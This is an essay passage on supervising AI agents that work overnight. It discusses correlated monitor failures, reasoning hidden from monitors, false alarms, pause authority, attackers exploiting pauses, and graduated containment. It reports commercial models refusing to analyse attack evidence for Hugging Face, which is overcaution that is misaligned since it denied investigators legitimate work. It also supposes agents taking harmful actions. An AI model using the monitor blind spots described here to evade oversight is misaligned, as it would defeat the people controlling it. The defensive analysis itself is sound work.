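Monitors can miss harmful actions, and they may make the same mistakes as the agent they watch. Suppose an agent takes a harmful action in 1% of its jobs. If the monitor fails independently of the agent and misses 10% of these actions, harm gets through in 0.1% of jobs. If both come from similar models and misread the same situations, the monitor might miss half, and harm would get through in 0.5% of jobs. Using a different company's model for the monitor may help. Caps also help because they involve no judgement.

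Monitors may also be able to read less of newer models' reasoning. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra does part of its reasoning in a form other than ordinary language. OpenAI invited outside groups, including METR and Apollo Research, to assess its monitoring in November (OpenAI, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). These assessments should eventually give a better idea of how much the monitoring catches.

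An AI monitor can also refuse to analyse an attack. When Hugging Face tried to investigate the attack with leading commercial models, the models' safety filters blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to an open model on its own computers. A company that relies on AI at night should find out beforehand whether its monitor will process evidence of an attack.

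### False alarms and authority

Even an accurate monitor can wake people too often. If a company's agents take 10,000 actions a night and the monitor wrongly flags one in a thousand, the on-call engineer gets ten false pages a night. If a real problem occurs once every hundred nights, only about one page in a thousand is genuine, and few engineers would keep responding to them.

Extra layers of review reduce false alarms but also dismiss some real problems. If two more reviews each dismiss 90% of the false flags and 5% of the real ones, the engineer gets one false page every ten nights, but nearly a tenth of the real problems never reach anyone. OpenAI has faced a similar choice with its long-running model. According to IT Brief, OpenAI's first controls were deliberately cautious, and the company later adjusted them to interrupt the work less often.

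Someone must also have the authority to act on the page. Software can be allowed to pause an agent, because a mistaken pause usually causes only a delay. Restarting the agent is riskier because the fault may still be there, so that decision is better left to a person.

Night limits are hard to apply to on-call agents. As Hochstein points out, an agent can fix a system only if it has permission to change it without asking, and night limits take that permission away. The Kiro agent avoids the conflict by leaving the decision to an engineer. A company could go further and let its on-call agent try one reversible repair, such as restarting a service, and page someone if that fails. This would also limit the repeated failed repairs that worry Hochstein.

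### When stopping does harm

Pausing an agent that sorts invoices causes little disruption, but pausing other agents can cause a lot, even when nobody is in danger. After the July intrusion, OpenAI stopped much of its research that ran code or used the internet, and later paused some training for two weeks. It says the new security requirements have caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

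Attackers can exploit a pause. If one suspicious e-mail at 5:05 p.m. on Friday shuts down a company's ordering agent until Monday, a competitor or blackmailer can cause almost 64 hours of lost work, and do it again the next week. An attacker might also set off false alarms until the engineers disable the pause, then begin the real attack.

A graduated response makes this less attractive. Anthony (2026), in *ServiceNow says AI agent kill switches need business context*, describes ServiceNow's argument that containment should depend on the risk, the agent's permissions and the business process it supports. The ordering agent could first block the sender, then lose its permission to make payments while still taking orders, and shut down completely only if the trouble continues. This keeps more of the business running, but each extra step gives a real attacker more time.

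Stopping an agent halfway through a task can also do damage. An agent that has moved half the customer records to a new database may leave both copies unusable if it stops there. Letting the agent finish or undo the current batch is safer, provided that takes minutes and the agent isn't using the time to make things worse.

Stopping is dangerous for some agents. If an agent that blocks intruders pauses whenever its behaviour looks odd, an intruder can disable it by making its behaviour look odd. Stalled cars can also cause harm, as when Waymo's delayed an ambulance. Such agents need a mode in which they can do less but are still safe. A defence agent could keep its existing blocks and continue to disconnect infected machines from the network, but lose the ability to delete files or change other people's access. A car could pull over where it obstructs nobody, if it can find such a place.

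Even a good reduced mode may last only a short time before someone has to decide what to do next. A company that runs agents at night will probably have to pay for people who can take over at any hour.
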